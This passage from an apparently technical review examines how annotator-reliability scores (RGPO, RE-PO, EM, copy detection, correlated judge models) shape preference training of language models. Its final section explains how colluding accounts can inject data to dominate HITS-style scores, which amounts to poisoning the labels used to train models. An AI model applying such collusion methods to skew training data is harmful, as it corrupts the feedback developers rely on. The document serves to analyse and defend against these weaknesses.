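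Weights that discounted contested pairs more heavily did worse. When the researchers used the agreement s itself as the weight, a 3–2 vote counted for about 3% as much as a unanimous one. The corrected win rate was 35.54%, the same as for standard DPO and about two points lower than with EM labels and no weights. The researchers think this happened because the smaller weights weakened the training. Another possible reason is that contested pairs still contain useful information, which these weights nearly remove.

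EM labels change some winners and drop the pairs that are ties under EM. In MultiPref, 12.27% of pairs were ties under an unweighted vote and 29.03% were ties under EM. In HelpSteer2, the share rose from 11.71% to 31.90%. On MultiPref, RGPO therefore trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. At least 1,753 of the dropped pairs had a winner by simple vote. The smaller dataset probably explains why training was faster, since each epoch with DPO on Llama took 19% less time, matching the reduction in pairs. The researchers credit the cleaner signal instead.

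They did run one comparison with simple filtering. Before training with DPO, they removed the annotations that MultiPref's annotators had themselves marked as unsure or as random guesses. This raised the corrected win rate to 36.08% and the Arena-Hard result to 45.20%. The Arena-Hard gain was about half of RGPO's. But the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 annotations, about 4%, which doesn't match the amount of data that RGPO drops.

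A better control would train with plain DPO on the unweighted vote's labels, after dropping the 1,753 most evenly split pairs that still have a winner. If that run also reached about 37.5%, the annotator scores would have contributed little beyond identifying close votes, which can be done by counting. Without that run, dropping pairs could account for anything from a small part to nearly all of the gain from EM labels.

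### Crowd-BT, the model behind RE-PO

RGPO scores the annotators before training the model. RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization) does both at the same time, using an idea from an older ranking method.

The Bradley-Terry model, originally a way of ranking competitors in sport, gives each item a score and assumes that people prefer item i to item j with probability σ(score of i – score of j). In 2013, Xi Chen, Paul Bennett, Kevyn Collins-Thompson and Eric Horvitz added a reliability η for each worker and called the result Crowd-BT. In this model, a worker prefers i to j with probability

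- η × σ(score of i – score of j) + (1 – η) × σ(score of j – score of i)

A worker with η = 1 follows the scores, one with η = ½ guesses, and one with η = 0 reverses them. Maximising the probability of all the observed choices gives the item scores and the reliabilities together. When data is sparse, some items may have no chain of comparisons connecting them. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains that Chen and his coauthors dealt with this by adding an imaginary item, which an imaginary perfect worker compares twice with every real item. The imaginary item wins one of the two comparisons and loses the other.

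Crowd-BT still serves as a baseline for newer methods, for example in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026). *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a related Bayesian method that also estimates each rater's quality.

Crowd-BT needs the same items, such as images, to appear in many comparisons. In preference data for language models, most responses appear in only one pair, so there is little data for estimating a separate score for each. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these separate scores with the language model itself, which can score a response it has never seen.

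### The model as a judge of its annotators

With the DPO loss, RE-PO repeats these steps for each batch of pairs:

1. Calculate p = σ(u), the model's probability that the label is right, ignoring who supplied it.
2. Combine p with the annotator's reliability η to get w = pη / (pη + (1 – p)(1 – η)).
3. Train the model on the pair with a label softened to w.
4. Move η a tenth of the way towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch.

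In log-odds, step 2 becomes

- ln(w/(1 – w)) = u + ln(η/(1 – η))

This is the weighted vote of the one-coin model, with the language model as a second voter. An annotator with η = 0.9 has a weight of 2.2. The language model's weight is its margin u, which has no upper limit, so it outvotes the annotator when it assigns a probability above 90% to the label being wrong.

The table compares the push of DPO and RE-PO on one pair, leaving out β, for an annotator with η = 0.9:

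| Model's probability that the label is right | Combined probability w | Push under DPO | Push under RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The further the model's preference is from the label, the harder DPO pushes it towards the label, whereas RE-PO barely pushes it once the gap is large enough. Cao and colleagues say that training reverses direction when w is close to zero, but their formula doesn't do that for an annotator who is more accurate than chance. If η is above one half, w is always larger than p, so the pair still pushes the model slightly towards its label.

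RE-PO estimated that one label had about a 4% chance of being right and gave it almost no weight. The label came from a task where the model had to classify a text by giving only a number from 1 to 14. Both responses gave the right number, 13, but the preferred one went on to invent more problems and solve them, some incorrectly, while the rejected one added only a short explanation.

Agreement between annotators is informative only if they label the same items, and many preference datasets have one label per pair. RE-PO uses the model as a judge, so unlike the earlier methods, it can score an annotator who shares no pairs with anyone. The model applies what it learned from other people's labels on similar prompts.

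But the model has learned from the labels it judges. Once it has trained on a pair, it tends to agree with that pair's label, which raises w and then the annotator's η. Karger and colleagues removed this kind of self-agreement by excluding a worker's own answer from the evidence about that worker. RE-PO has no such exclusion, which may be one reason why most of the 227 MultiPref annotators end up with reliabilities close to 1. Another, harmless reason is that RE-PO assumes even a perfectly reliable annotator may choose either response when the two are nearly equal, so a high η doesn't imply agreement on close calls.

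### Results and the calibration theorem

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four training methods, DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, and tested each on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CPO drops the reference model and adds a term that makes the preferred response more likely. The researchers also tried label smoothing, which softens every label by the same fixed amount. The table shows corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

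| Method | Mistral, standard | Mistral, smoothing | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, smoothing | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improved all eight results, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and beat label smoothing in six of them. It took about 11% more training time on average.

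The data in these experiments doesn't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from a single virtual annotator. There is therefore only one value of η for the whole dataset, and w varies between pairs only with the model's estimate of which answer is better. The gains support letting a model override labels to which it assigns a low probability, but they don't show whether the method can tell good annotators from bad ones.

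Their one real test with several annotators used MultiPref, with a separate η for each of the 227 people. Compared with plain DPO, the corrected win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Showing what the individual scores contributed would also require a run on MultiPref with a single shared η.

The largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, depends on the settings. With a starting η of 0.9 and an update rate of one tenth, the win rate was 35.5%. Other starting values gave 30.9% to 31.4%, and other update rates gave 30.1% to 33.4%. All of these beat standard DPO, which scored 28.5%, but a developer who doesn't choose the best settings should expect a gain closer to two or three points.

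Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimates of η converge to the annotators' true reliabilities. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the true preferences. The model must also assign a probability other than 50% to at least some pairs, because otherwise its predictions can't be used to estimate an annotator's reliability. Under these conditions, the log-likelihood has a single peak in η, at the true value, and repeating the update converges to that value from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

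This approach depends almost entirely on the calibration assumption. Scoring annotators would be easy if the model already matched the true preferences, but in practice the model is still learning those preferences from the annotators it scores. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

The researchers tested the theorem with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave each simulated annotator a copy of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and added known amounts of noise to the copies. They used GPT-4o's labels only to measure each annotator's true reliability. The estimated reliabilities followed the true ones closely, both in tests with one annotator and in tests with two, one of whom got steadily worse. This artificial noise is a favorable case because a model can average it out. A mistake that many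 annotators share would be much harder for the model to detect.

### Models that vote on their own training data

A labelling system for price statistics shows more clearly the risk of letting a model vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a rule that was used in production to sort product names from shop receipts. Annotators vote on whether a name belongs in a category, and each starts with a weight of 1. After each weighted vote, those who agreed with the result gain 0.1, up to a maximum of 2, and those who disagreed lose 0.1, down to a minimum of 0.

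Beskorovainyi tested this rule on simulated annotators because the real data was confidential. Each of 60 runs had 1,500 items and 12 annotators. Five annotators were experts who were right 85% to 97% of the time, five were mediocre (58% to 72%), and two were right only 35% to 50% of the time. The weighted rule did no better than majority voting with three votes per item, but was about two points more accurate with seven. EM with confusion matrices beat majority voting by six to seven points.

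The weights failed because they rose to the maximum of 2. If an annotator agrees with the result 65% of the time, their weight rises by an average of 0.03 per vote and goes from 1 to 2 in about 33 votes. With three votes per item, each annotator votes 375 times per run, so nearly all the experts and mediocre annotators end up at 2. Even the two worst annotators had a median final weight of 1.9, because each cast one of the three votes on any item they judged and the result was wrong on a fifth of the items. Beskorovainyi recommends EM, or at least weights based on log-odds.

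The choice also affected the classifiers trained on the labels. With three votes per item, a classifier that used short sequences of letters reached an F1 score of 0.956 with either majority or weighted labels and 0.973 with EM labels. A weaker classifier that used only whole words scored 0.952 with all three kinds of label. Better labels helped only where label errors limited the classifier. The simulation favors EM because the simulated annotators err independently and at constant rates, as the probability models assume.

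In the production system, a classifier that passes a quality check joins the vote with the same starting weight as a person. Beskorovainyi warns that the classifier could reinforce its own errors, and suggests giving it a lower maximum weight than people and reserving some items for human votes only. He didn't test either safeguard. RE-PO has the same feedback loop and doesn't limit the model's weight, so similar safeguards would make sense there.

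### Other ways to score feedback

No published method appears to run HITS on preference data for training language models. The closest method is *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which trains reinforcement learning agents from a crowd's preferences. It codes each choice as +1 or –1, calculates the covariance between each pair of users' choices, and uses the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix to weight their votes.

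*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) shows that if users err independently, the entries of the leading eigenvector are proportional to their balanced accuracies, measured relative to chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of a user's accuracy on items whose true answer is +1 and their accuracy on items whose true answer is –1. Like the signed scores but unlike HITS, covariance counts disagreement against users. It also subtracts each user's average vote, so someone who always picks the left response gets no credit. For the same reason, A and B would get zero weight in the nine-pair table, where they always choose X. The method therefore needs some pairs in which the better response comes first and some in which it comes second.

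Two other kinds of score don't depend on agreement between annotators, so they can reveal faults in an annotator whom everyone else agrees with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each annotator's contribution to the reward model's loss by a self-consistency score. The score would combine how stable the person's choices are over time, under different wordings and when the responses are shown in a different order. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate how each piece of feedback affects the reward model's performance, and use the estimates to detect common biases and help annotators match expert feedback more closely.

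A single reliability score also can't describe an annotator who is careful but favors long responses. Ferrara and colleagues give each annotator a bias b towards a chosen attribute, such as length. When only the preferred response has that attribute, the push becomes β × σ(–u – b). With u = 0 and b = 1, it falls from 0.50 to 0.27, because the bias explains part of the choice. If the same annotator prefers the response without the attribute, the push rises to 0.73. On MultiPref, this correction removed about half of the increase in response length that DPO caused. We can learn from the votes how the annotators' biases differ, but we can't tell a bias that everyone shares from real quality.

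### Small models, automatic judges and missing identities

The language models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. For RGPO, the researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, and they caution that they haven't tested larger models or training all of a model's parameters. Random errors may affect larger models less, which would leave less for reliability scores to correct.

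Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* lists a single random seed for training, and its tests with different values of λ produced corrected win rates between 36.1% and 39.1%, with no clear trend. That 3-point range is slightly wider than RGPO's gain over DPO in the same setting. The best result came from λ = 3, where a unanimous pair has only 1.3 times the weight of a 3–2 pair. Every value of λ beat standard DPO on both the corrected win rate and Arena-Hard, so the method probably helps, but the exact weights seem to matter little.

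All the win rates also come from comparisons judged by language models. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref evaluation with a different judge, and the gain for Llama was 4.1 points instead of 4.4. The result therefore doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, although the two judges could share the same biases. A win rate also can't show whether the labels that a method corrected or ignored were wrong.

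Few datasets record who supplied each label, and this is the hardest problem to work around. Ferrara and colleagues describe MultiPref as one of the few public preference datasets that identify annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't, so the RGPO team treated all the annotations listed first as the work of one annotator, all those listed second as the work of another, and so on. They argue that this still captures useful information, because the scores in the six positions differ in their averages and in the size of the gap between the two responses.

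But a score for a position in a list, rather than for a person, can't identify a careless annotator. If RGPO worked mainly by finding the good annotators, it should help less on HelpSteer2 than on MultiPref. With DPO, it helped slightly more on HelpSteer2, where the two models gained 3.0 and 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 and 1.1 on MultiPref. RE-PO's results are similar. Its gains with DPO were 3.0 and 4.4 points when it scored 227 real annotators, and 7.0 and 3.3 points when it treated a whole dataset as the work of one annotator. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from spotting doubtful labels, which doesn't require knowing who supplied them.

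## When disagreement is not error and agreement is not evidence

The scoring methods described so far treat agreement as a sign of reliability. They assume that each item has one true answer and that sources err independently. Both assumptions can fail even when annotators are honest and careful.

### Seventy annotators against thirty

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same 100 preference pairs. In 80 pairs, one response is plainly better, and everyone chooses it. In the other 20, one response is blunt and the other is gentle. Seventy annotators always choose the blunt response, and thirty always choose the gentle one. Nobody misreads anything, and everyone would choose the same way again a month later.

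Majority voting labels the blunt response as better in all 20 contested pairs. EM then counts 100 correct answers for each of the 70 annotators and 80 for each of the 30. Adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong answer to each record gives reliabilities of 99% and 79%, and so weights of 4.6 and 1.35. The 30 cast 30% of the votes on each contested pair but have only 11% of the total weight. Under the one-coin model, the probability that the blunt response is better is almost 100%.

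The penalty grows with the share of contested pairs. If half the pairs were contested, the 30 annotators in the minority would match the majority half the time and get a weight of zero, like annotators who toss coins. If more than half were contested, the minority's weight would be negative, and each of their votes for a gentle response would count in favor of the blunt one. HITS also penalizes the minority. If every pair were contested, the two groups would have no answers in common, and after ten rounds the 30's scores would be 0.0002 times the 70's.

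The table contains a clue that the 30 are not careless. Two independent annotators who are each right half the time agree on only half the items, whereas any two of the 30 agree on everything. The one-coin model can't use this clue because it has only one number for each annotator. Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, point out that even the more complex models based on Dawid-Skene assume that each item has a single true label.

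### What annotators are for

Whether a developer should accept this loss of influence depends on why the annotators' judgments matter. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, they supply information about facts, either about the world or about what a community believes. Under authority, they have a right to decide because they represent the wider population.

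The last column of the table is an inference from these roles, and the examples are Coyne's.

| Role | Example | Is a lower weight for disagreeing with other annotators justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Only if the majority shares the designers' taste |
| Evidence about the world | Is this medication dosage correct? | Yes, if errors are independent |
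| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | No |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | No |

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. One of their criteria for selecting annotators was at least 75% agreement with the researchers. This reliability score measures agreement with the designers, and scores based on agreement among annotators are a poor substitute for it. If the designers preferred gentle responses, scores based on agreement among annotators would penalize the 30 annotators the designers should keep.

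On factual questions, reliability weights work as the probability models predict. A pharmacist's answer about a dosage should count for more than a guess, even when guessers are a large majority.

When feedback is meant to describe a community's views, the 30% who prefer gentle responses are part of the answer. A developer may still correct the sample, for example by giving more weight to a group with too few annotators, but that correction depends on the makeup of the population, not on who agrees with whom. Reliability weights would make sense if annotators were asked "Would most people find this offensive?", because some people predict their neighbours' views better than others. The developer would then have to check the predictions against a survey.

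Coyne compares annotators who have authority to a "mini-legislature" that developers should choose at random from the population. Weighting these annotators by how often they agree with each other would take votes away from members because they were outvoted. A developer could still discard choices that someone made without reading the responses, since those choices express no judgment.

In practice, annotators usually choose the better response overall, which combines judgments about facts, tone and offensiveness. The 30 may be excellent judges of dosages who also like a gentle tone. A single weight for their choices would then be right for dosages but wrong for tone. Coyne recommends annotating each quality separately and matching the annotators' role to it. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne says that designers can apply the same three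 roles to that decision, but the original problem then arises again in deciding how much each quality counts.

### Whether annotators hold the preferences they report

Protecting minority preferences only makes sense if people actually hold them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations don't reflect genuine preferences, and they tested this on two datasets. In PRISM, where people score a chatbot's responses, some people scored an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 such cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and the average gap was 35 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

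The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to annotators having no preference and 14 to preferences they constructed on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled preference. This breakdown is less informative than it seems, because the researchers separated the first two categories by content. They counted swings on a greeting as a missing preference, and swings on a question like whether Kanye is a good role model as a constructed one.

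In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, one person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

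Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what would happen if developers removed the most inconsistent annotators. The majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, so filtering makes the labels stricter. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. But part of this pattern could be an artefact of the scale. If someone rates nearly everything close to 100, their ratings can't differ much from each other, so strict annotators look consistent whether or not they read carefully.

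A weight based on self-consistency therefore also changes whose values count. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether such a weight improves a reward model. It would not reduce the influence of the 30 annotators in the example, because they are perfectly consistent.

Consistent annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. If that explains the 70-30 split, the developer should rewrite the instructions before weighting anyone's answers.

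### The latent preference as a summary

Methods such as RGPO estimate a latent preference behind the votes. Their defenders can reply that using these methods doesn't require believing that a true answer exists, because the latent preference may be only a statistical summary of what people choose. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this argument for individuals. They say that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be defensible.

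In the 70/30 example, a faithful summary of the contested pair would give the blunt response a probability of 0.70. Counting each annotator's reliability weight as a share of the vote raises it to 0.89, and the one-coin model raises it to practically 1. Both methods overstate the majority's share, and the one-coin model all but removes the minority from the summary. The reply therefore supports softening the label to the share of votes, which requires no reliability scores.

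It also can't justify giving annotators who vote at random the same score as annotators who hold a minority view, which happens when half the pairs are contested. A developer would want to remove the random votes and keep the minority ones. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly object that the extra parameters in richer noise models can fit the variation in the votes without distinguishing a missing preference from one that depends on context.

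### How shared false claims reveal copying

The other assumption, that errors are independent, fails most obviously when one source copies another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) give an example in *Data Fusion* with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five researchers, and the second about three. The third is right about only two, and the fourth and fifth copy from it. Majority voting among the first three sources gets four researchers right and ties on the last. When the two copiers are included, the majority is wrong about three.

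Agreement alone doesn't prove copying, because accurate sources agree on many true values. A shared false value is much stronger evidence of copying, because independent sources rarely give the same false value when many are possible.

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, every item has ten possible false values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. The formulas from *Data Fusion* then give these probabilities for one item:

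| What the two sources claim | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.4% | 16% | 40 |
| Different values | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

Multiplying the ratios over all shared items gives the strength of the evidence for copying. The algorithm, AccuCopy, then reduces the vote of each likely copier to the part that is probably independent. It repeatedly recalculates the likelihood of copying, the confidence in each value and the accuracy of each source, in turn. Dong and colleagues stress that the algorithm must account for copying from the first round. Otherwise a widely copied source wins the early votes, its errors are treated as true, and sharing those errors no longer counts as evidence of copying.

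The researchers tested AccuCopy on author lists from 877 online bookstores, using the covers of 100 books as the answer key. Majority voting had a precision of 0.71. Weighting sources by accuracy raised precision to 0.79, and allowing for copying raised it to 0.83. AccuCopy, which does both, reached 0.87, only four books better than allowing for copying alone. The 143 books on which AccuCopy and majority voting disagreed provide stronger evidence. The researchers checked them all by hand and found AccuCopy right on 119 and majority voting right on 15.

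Copy detection works less well on preference pairs, which have only one false answer. With the same settings, two independent annotators both choose the false answer 4% of the time, while a copier and its original both choose it 17% of the time. The ratio of the second rate to the first drops from 40 to about 4.

AccuCopy would also misjudge the minority in the 70/30 example. Any two of the 30 annotators share 20 claims that are false by the majority's labels, and they never differ. Those 20 claims alone make the table trillions of times more probable under copying than under independence. AccuCopy would therefore discount most of the 30 votes as duplicates, although the annotators may never have met. The 70 agree with each other just as consistently, but their agreement is weak evidence of copying because the algorithm treats their claims as true.

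### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models can also make the same false claims without copying from one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

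Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong options may be more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make several correct models look wrong together. The independence assumption would still fail under either explanation, because the models' votes would not be separate evidence against the key.

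Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader usually overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. Scoring annotators by their agreement with a model should produce the same distortion.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in models that judge preference pairs. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, they calculate the number of independent votes as

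- n / (1 + (n – 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every judge counts fully, and if ρ is 1, all of them together count as one. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a set of comparisons with reference answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
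| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth less than two independent votes. Although the panel of eleven has the most independent votes, the three best judges label more pairs correctly.

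Better weighting doesn't replace the evidence lost when judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, using datasets where 100 people had labelled each item. On the main dataset, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. EM with confusion matrices was right on 70.7% of all items and majority voting on 72.0%, probably because shared errors distorted EM's reliability estimates.

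Kohli took the most common human label as the truth and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity explains only a small part of the result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes, and on RewardBench they were worth 2.0.

Human panels did better, with ten labels equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli drew those ten labels at random from each item's pooled answers, which treats people as interchangeable, so the calculation can't detect a group like the 30, whose members agree with each other across many items.

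*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure of majority voting. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper interprets as knowledge that the group has but can't aggregate. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if the questions had four options, fifteen independent random guesses would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of them.

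### Models that score each other

EigenBench applies mutual reinforcement directly to language models. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, use it to measure how well models fit a written set of values, such as kindness, when no answer key exists. It works as follows:

1. Two models respond to the same scenario, without knowing the values on which a judge will compare them.
2. A third model compares the responses, in both orders, and chooses one or declares a tie.
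3. A statistical model, fitted to many such comparisons, gives T(i, j), the share of judge i's trust that goes to model j.
4. Each model's score t(j) is the sum of t(i) × T(i, j) over all judges i.

The last step uses the same kind of calculation as PageRank, with judgments in place of links. A high-scoring model has more influence as a judge because Chang and colleagues assume that models that fit the values better also recognise them better in others. They consider this plausible for kindness but less so for plain speaking.

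In a test of the method against known answers, 15 models answered 448 graduate-level science questions and judged each other's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. This is good evidence that agreement can identify competence when each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones.

Kindness has no such answer to converge on. For this trait, the researchers compared the models' judgments with those of human volunteers. On average, a model differed from a person about as much as two people differed from each other. That is reassuring about any single model, but it doesn't show whether the models all differ from people in the same direction. If they do, adding more models won't remove the shared bias, whereas differences between people can cancel out in a large group.

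Judges can also disagree about what a value means. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues had one model play 20 historical figures and judge kindness in each role. The judges spread out along a line from secular figures, such as Feynman and Lenin, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. EigenBench still combines their views into a single ranking, giving the most weight to judges who score well themselves. The ranking measures how well a model fits these judges' collective idea of kindness, so adding or removing judges could change the ranking.

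### Separate scores for types of item

When annotators differ in skill rather than values, scoring each annotator separately on each type of item can help. Suppose one annotator is right on 90% of medical pairs and 60% of legal ones, and two others have the reverse record. With equal numbers of each type, all three have an overall reliability of 75%, so weighting by that score amounts to majority voting. Separate scores let the medical specialist outvote the other two on medical pairs, which raises accuracy on those pairs from 79% to 90%.

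Developers often don't know the types in advance. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) infers them from the answers. They code answers as +1 and –1, calculate how similar the answer patterns are for each pair of items, and take the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. Items whose entries are above average in absolute value form the easy group, and the rest the hard group. On most of their real datasets, scoring the groups separately gave better labels than scoring everything together.

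This also solves a problem with the nine-pair table, where adding 100 unanimous pairs led EM to the wrong answer on pair 9. The procedure would put all 102 unanimous pairs in the easy group, leaving the seven contested ones. Among those seven, A and B each match the majority six times, and C, D and E each match it five times. A and B therefore get a weight of 1.79 each, and C, D and E get 0.92 each, so the two votes for X outweigh the three for Y by 3.58 to 2.75.

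But separating the types would make the problem worse in the 70/30 example. If the 20 pairs about tone became a separate type, the 30 would disagree with the majority on all of them and have an estimated reliability near zero.

### Keeping groups apart

Accounting for the 30 requires a method that groups annotators as well as items. Weerasoriya and colleagues' model jointly assigns items and annotators to clusters and estimates how each annotator cluster labels each item cluster. It then replaces an item's few labels with an average over the annotator clusters, weighted by size. In the example, one cluster would choose the blunt response 100% of the time and the other 0%, so the weighted average would be 70%, the correct share.

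Pooling similar items is useful because most items have few labels. If three random annotators judge a contested pair from the example, they will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the pair will look uncontroversial. Pooling can still go wrong if it groups items with different splits of opinion. A label of 0.70 only makes the trained model less certain, so it will still lean towards blunt responses for everyone, including users who agree with the 30.

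### Rewarding agreement across camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes about misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. In simplified form, the scoring program fits each rating as

- rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

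The program estimates the viewpoints from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the viewpoint term explains the difference. A note appears on the post only if its separate helpfulness score is high.

Suppose the 70 annotators have a viewpoint of +1 and the 30 have –1, the first two terms are zero, and ratings are 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. A note that all of the 70 and none of the 30 find helpful gets a helpfulness score of 0.5. A note that 60% of each group finds helpful gets 0.6, so it ranks higher, even though more annotators overall find the first note helpful (70% versus 60%).

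The same idea could work for preference pairs. With choices coded as +1 and –1, the 80 easy pairs would get a common score of 1 and the 20 contested pairs a score of 0. The 30 annotators would lose no reliability for their votes on the contested pairs, because their viewpoint explains those votes. The developer would still have to decide what to do with the contested pairs, which have no common verdict, and that decision depends on the role the annotators are meant to play.

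Agreement across camps is stronger evidence than agreement within one, but only against errors that the camps don't share. If both camps like long responses, a preference for length would count as common ground. Similar reasoning applies to models used as judges. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones, compared with more than 0.4 among the frontier models. A verdict that both kinds of model support therefore rests on more independent evidence than one that only frontier models support, although the small models are much less accurate.

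In 2025, the team behind Community Notes and several academic researchers proposed training language models to write notes, with the community's ratings as feedback. They called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. People would still decide which notes to show. The goal of training would be agreement across viewpoints rather than the majority's preference, and this would suit contested topics better. But the model could also learn wording that appeals to both sides whether or not the note is accurate, and the ratings alone might not reveal this problem.

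## How injected data defeats the scores

Unlike honest annotators, who mislead the scoring methods only by accident, an adversary deliberately chooses which claims to make, on which items, and from how many accounts. The adversary can defeat the scores just by adding data that makes one of the assumptions behind them false, without breaking into a system or changing anyone else's data.

### Tightly linked groups

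HITS can give all the authority to a few pages if their owner controls a few hubs that link to all of them. Suppose 60 honest hubs each link to 4 of 80 pages, so that each page receives 3 links. In every round, a page adds up three hub scores and a hub adds up four page scores, so all the scores in this group grow by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12. If an attacker creates 4 hubs that all link to the same 4 new pages, the scores in that group grow faster, by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16 per round.

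The honest group has 240 links to the attacker's 16, but the attacker's scores grow faster, and repeated normalisation leaves only the fastest-growing scores. If all pages start equal, an honest page's score is 75% of an attacker page's after one round, 6% after ten and 0.3% after twenty, and it approaches zero with further rounds.

The growth factor depends on how densely a group is linked, not on its size, and the same holds for a table of claims. If three honest annotators judge each pair and each annotator judges 100 pairs, their scores grow by a factor of at most 300 per round, even if there are thousands of annotators. Four accounts that all judge the same 100 pairs and always agree reach 400. A company can keep the four accounts from meeting on the same items by assigning pairs at random, but this doesn't work for website owners or for users who rate a chatbot's replies, because they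 choose their own items.

Kleinberg noted that many pages from one domain sometimes link to a single page because of an advertisement or some other kind of "collusion". He suggested counting at most four to eight such links per domain, but did not do so in his own experiments.

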